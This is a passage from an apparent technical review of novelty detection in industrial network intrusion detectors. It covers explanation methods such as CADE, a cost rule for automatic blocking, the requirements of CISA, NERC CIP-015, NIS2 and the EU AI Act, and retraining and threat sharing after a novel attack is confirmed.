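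Older methods look for a few changes that would make the detector accept the flow. Yang and colleagues argue that this fails when the flow is too far away for a few changes to be enough. They tested their method, CADE, on CIC-IDS2018 with infiltration attacks left out of training. The rejected flows lay at an average distance of 11.7 from the nearest centre. Replacing randomly chosen features reduced the distance to 11.5, an older boundary-based method to 6.2, and CADE to 2.3. CADE chose 16 of the 83 features on average and took about three seconds per flow, which is fast enough for a hundred alerts a day.

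The chosen features therefore account for most of the distance but rarely all of it, since only 1.4% of the altered flows came close enough for the system to accept them. A list of 16 features is also long for a control-room operator at night, although a security analyst could work through it. Yang and colleagues checked some malware explanations against published reports on the same families, but did not test whether the explanations helped analysts make better decisions.

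CADE also ranks rejected samples by distance, so that analysts see the strangest first. On the intrusion data, the ranking reached an average F1 of 0.96 for finding the unseen attack. But more than a quarter of the test flows belonged to that attack, so an operator should expect a much smaller share of alarms to be real. Many of the malware samples counted as false rejections were new variants of known families, which an analyst would probably want to see. Yang and colleagues also suggest grouping the rejected samples, so that analysts need to examine only a few from each group.

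CADE's explanations can point to features that the classifier never uses, because its autoencoder is separate from the classifier. Several later methods try to connect the explanation more closely to the model or to the attacker's behaviour. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) describes one called DREAM, which explains new Android malware through behaviour concepts. Another compares readable rules learned from original malware with rules learned from evolved versions, and reports which features changed. A third explains why a detector treats some Windows malware as unfamiliar, and checks whether the explanation is consistent with the detector's decision. *Thwarting Cybersecurity Attacks with Explainable Concept Drift* (2024) aims to find the affected features and the network weights that need retuning.

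The methods in the 2026 survey deal mainly with malware files. An operator would want an explanation such as "a write command to the dosing pump, outside working hours". Good results on malware are only weak evidence that these methods could produce such an explanation from plant traffic.

### Whether to block automatically

An automatic response to a high novelty score could stop an attack before anyone has read the alarm. It would also act on every false alarm. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, A the harm that blocking would prevent if it is, and B the harm of blocking harmless traffic. Blocking is worthwhile on average if

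p × A > (1 − p) × B, or p > B / (A + B)

Suppose that 9% of "unknown" verdicts are real and that A is 100. Ending a contractor's remote session does little harm, so B might be 1. The required probability is then 1%, and the detector should end the session. Stopping the dosing pump might have a B of 50, which raises the required probability to 33%, so that decision should wait for a person.

Blocking even one connection can be harmful in a control system. A typical SWaT controller polls roughly 290,000 times a day. If a detector wrongly flagged one poll in 10,000 and cut the connection for ten minutes each time, operators would lose readings from that controller about once an hour, for a total of about four hours a day. An intruder who understood the rule could also send odd traffic to make the detector cut the connection.

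The US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of industrial equipment unless a person is involved in the decision. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice, and that false alarms can cause needless shutdowns and distract staff. NERC points out that many monitoring products are deliberately passive so that they are very unlikely to disturb the equipment.

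The case for a fast response is strongest where one message can do the damage, as in the substations that Manzoor and colleagues studied, because no analyst can review the message before it takes effect. A slammed valve may also leave only seconds to respond.

A safety system that shuts down a pump at a pressure limit can provide some of this protection. It works whether the cause is a known attack, a novel one or a broken part, so it does not need a novelty score. Operators can then limit the detector's automatic actions to steps that staff can easily reverse and that leave the control loop running, such as ending remote sessions, refusing changes to controller programs and starting to record every packet.

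This still does not cover harmful commands that come from a permitted machine and stay within the physical limits. A plant could require a second person to confirm every use of the few commands that could do serious harm, such as opening a breaker. That slows legitimate work but does not depend on a detector's false-alarm rate.

### What the rules and guidance require

None of the four main texts that bear on these detectors requires them to tell known attacks from novel ones.

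The voluntary joint guidance from CISA and its partners does not cover the distinction between known and novel attacks, but several of its recommendations apply to an "unknown" verdict. The agencies advise operators to know how many false positives to expect compared with the base rate of true ones, log the AI system's decisions, and train staff to check its output against other sensors or their own senses. They also recommend tools that explain a model's decisions, but consider it an open question whether current ones are adequate for industrial use.

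Under NERC's *CIP-015-1*, a North American standard, grid operators must monitor traffic inside the protected networks of their more important control systems, detect "anomalous network activity" and evaluate it to decide what to do. They must also protect the related data from deletion or alteration and keep it at least until they have finished responding to the activity. NERC defines "anomalous" as unexpected, undesired, unusual or undetermined, and accepts signature matching as well as anomaly detection. An operator could therefore comply using a detector that labels every novel attack as a known one, as long as it raises an alarm. The standard does not require operators to block anything.

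Federal regulators approved an expanded version, CIP-015-2, in August 2026. According to Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* (2026), the first version becomes enforceable at control centres in October 2028, and the second replaces it a year later and applies in full from October 2031.

*The EU's NIS2 directive.* This directive covers how organisations in important sectors report significant incidents. Its Article 23, which Springlex (2022) reproduces, sets three deadlines:

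- Within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, the organisation sends an early warning that indicates, where applicable, whether it suspects a malicious act.
- Within 72 hours, it sends an initial assessment of severity and impact, with any available indicators of compromise (traces such as addresses or file fingerprints).
- Within a month of that notification, it sends a final report, which includes the likely type of threat or root cause.

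An "unknown attack" verdict can be enough for the first deadline, since the organisation needs only a suspicion. Luxembourg's regulator, ILR, accepts an early warning even when the impact is still unclear. The type of attack matters for the final report, but staff should have investigated by then. The *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110* adds that reporting should not take resources away from handling the incident. A detector that saves the relevant flows and lists the deviating features would make the 72-hour report easier to write.

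As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Its recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. A detector that only warns security staff about attacks should therefore fall outside this category. The exclusion would be harder to claim for a detector that can also close a valve to protect the plant, because its purpose would no longer be solely cybersecurity.

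### After staff confirm a novel attack

Once staff know that an "unknown" verdict was a real attack, they can add that attack to the ones the detector knows. They first need to label its flows, including those from earlier stages that the detector passed as benign. NERC notes that monitoring tools can often search past traffic for newly discovered indicators. But CIP-015 does not require operators to keep traffic that nobody judged anomalous, so an operator that stores only the minimum may have deleted traffic from the start of the attack. NERC's drafters consider flow records cheap to store and slow to lose their value, which is a good reason to keep them for months.

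*Sharing the attack.* An attack that is new to one plant's detector may already be known at another, so sharing examples can help a plant recognise an attack before it arrives. NERC encourages grid operators to share what they find with government agencies and the electricity sector's information-sharing centre. A description of the commands and their order will probably be more useful to other plants than flow values, which vary between networks.

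Lenz, Weidmann and Henze (2026), in *Towards Selecting Threat Appropriate Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems*, propose using shared reports to choose detectors as well. Operators would report the attack techniques they encounter, and a database would record how well each detector finds each technique. To see whether the choice would matter, Lenz and colleagues tested four detectors on data from a water-distribution testbed. The table shows some of the results. Higher scores mean that a detector covers the duration of the attacks more fully.

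| Detector | What it monitors | All attacks | Denial of service | Loss of view (operators cannot see the process) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterArrivalTime | Gaps between packets | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Kitsune | Many traffic features | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| One-class support vector machine | Process state | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| GeCo | Process state | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

GeCo is the best detector overall, but the simple timing detector would be better for a plant that expects a flooding attack. The score measures only detection, so a database for choosing detectors would also need false-alarm rates. Inconsistent labels could also lead a plant to the wrong detector. For example, the description "Physical breakdown of pump X" fitted two different techniques. Companies may be reluctant to reveal attacks, so Lenz and colleagues suggest a government agency as a trusted intermediary.

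Switching to a detector that suits this month's attacks could mean missing last month's. Lenz and colleagues therefore suggest keeping several detectors and giving more weight to those that suit the current threats. A novel attack would not be in the database, which is another reason to run different kinds of detectors.

Unless the detector uses a Mahalanobis score, staff have to retrain it to add a new attack class. *MI²DAS* did this with a small labelled seed set, but the choice of samples to label also matters. Yang and colleagues tested a malware classifier on newer Android apps, where its F1 was 0.70. After they labelled 150 apps that CADE had picked out as unfamiliar and retrained the classifier, its F1 rose to 0.92, compared with 0.76 when Transcend, an earlier method, picked the 150 apps. The task was to separate malware from harmless apps, so the result supports CADE's choice of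 samples more than it supports adding new classes.

After an update adds a new attack class, the detector may mistake older attacks for the new one. Staff should run the old and new versions on the same stored flows and check every verdict that changed, because an average score can hide that the detector no longer recognizes a small class. They also need to reset the thresholds and repeat the held-out-family tests, since the new class can change how the detector handles the next novel attack.

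Automatic retraining makes this check more important. Barrett and colleagues keep their detector up to date by retraining it on a fixed-size buffer of recent flows. Examples of an attack type that has not appeared for a long time may drop out of the buffer, and the attack could become novel to the detector again. Permanently storing examples from every confirmed attack would prevent this.

### How often novelty matters

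In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It described them as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. This fits Jibunoh and colleagues' finding that even zero-day incidents usually combine a new vulnerability with familiar behaviour.

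Many plants need adequate network monitoring before novelty detection, because a site without monitoring will miss known attacks as well as novel ones. Dragos found adequate monitoring in only 46% of the industrial sites it assessed, though it sells such monitoring and its clients may not be typical. Correctly identifying an attack also matters more when attacks are faster, because staff have less time to discover that they are following the wrong response.

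Operators cannot infer from the Centre's statement how often a detector will meet a novel attack. The Centre means that the attacks are not new to security experts, but a technique experts have known for ten years can be new to a detector trained on five types of flood. The Centre can also judge only the attacks that people noticed, and truly new ones are more likely to go unnoticed. Industrial attacks may differ too. Dragos reports that the group behind Ukraine's 2016 power cut attacked wind and solar sites in December 2025, in the first large-scale coordinated attack of its kind.

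An operator can weigh the two needs with a rough calculation. Suppose a plant faces 50 intrusions a year, one of them of a type its detector has never seen. Correctly naming 90% of known attacks instead of 80% would improve the response to about five intrusions a year. Recognizing 80% of novel attacks instead of 30% would improve the response to one intrusion every two years. The second improvement is worth more only if mishandling a novel attack does at least ten times as much harm as mishandling a known one. That is unlikely at an office but quite possible at a water works, where a novel attack might change the chlorine dose.
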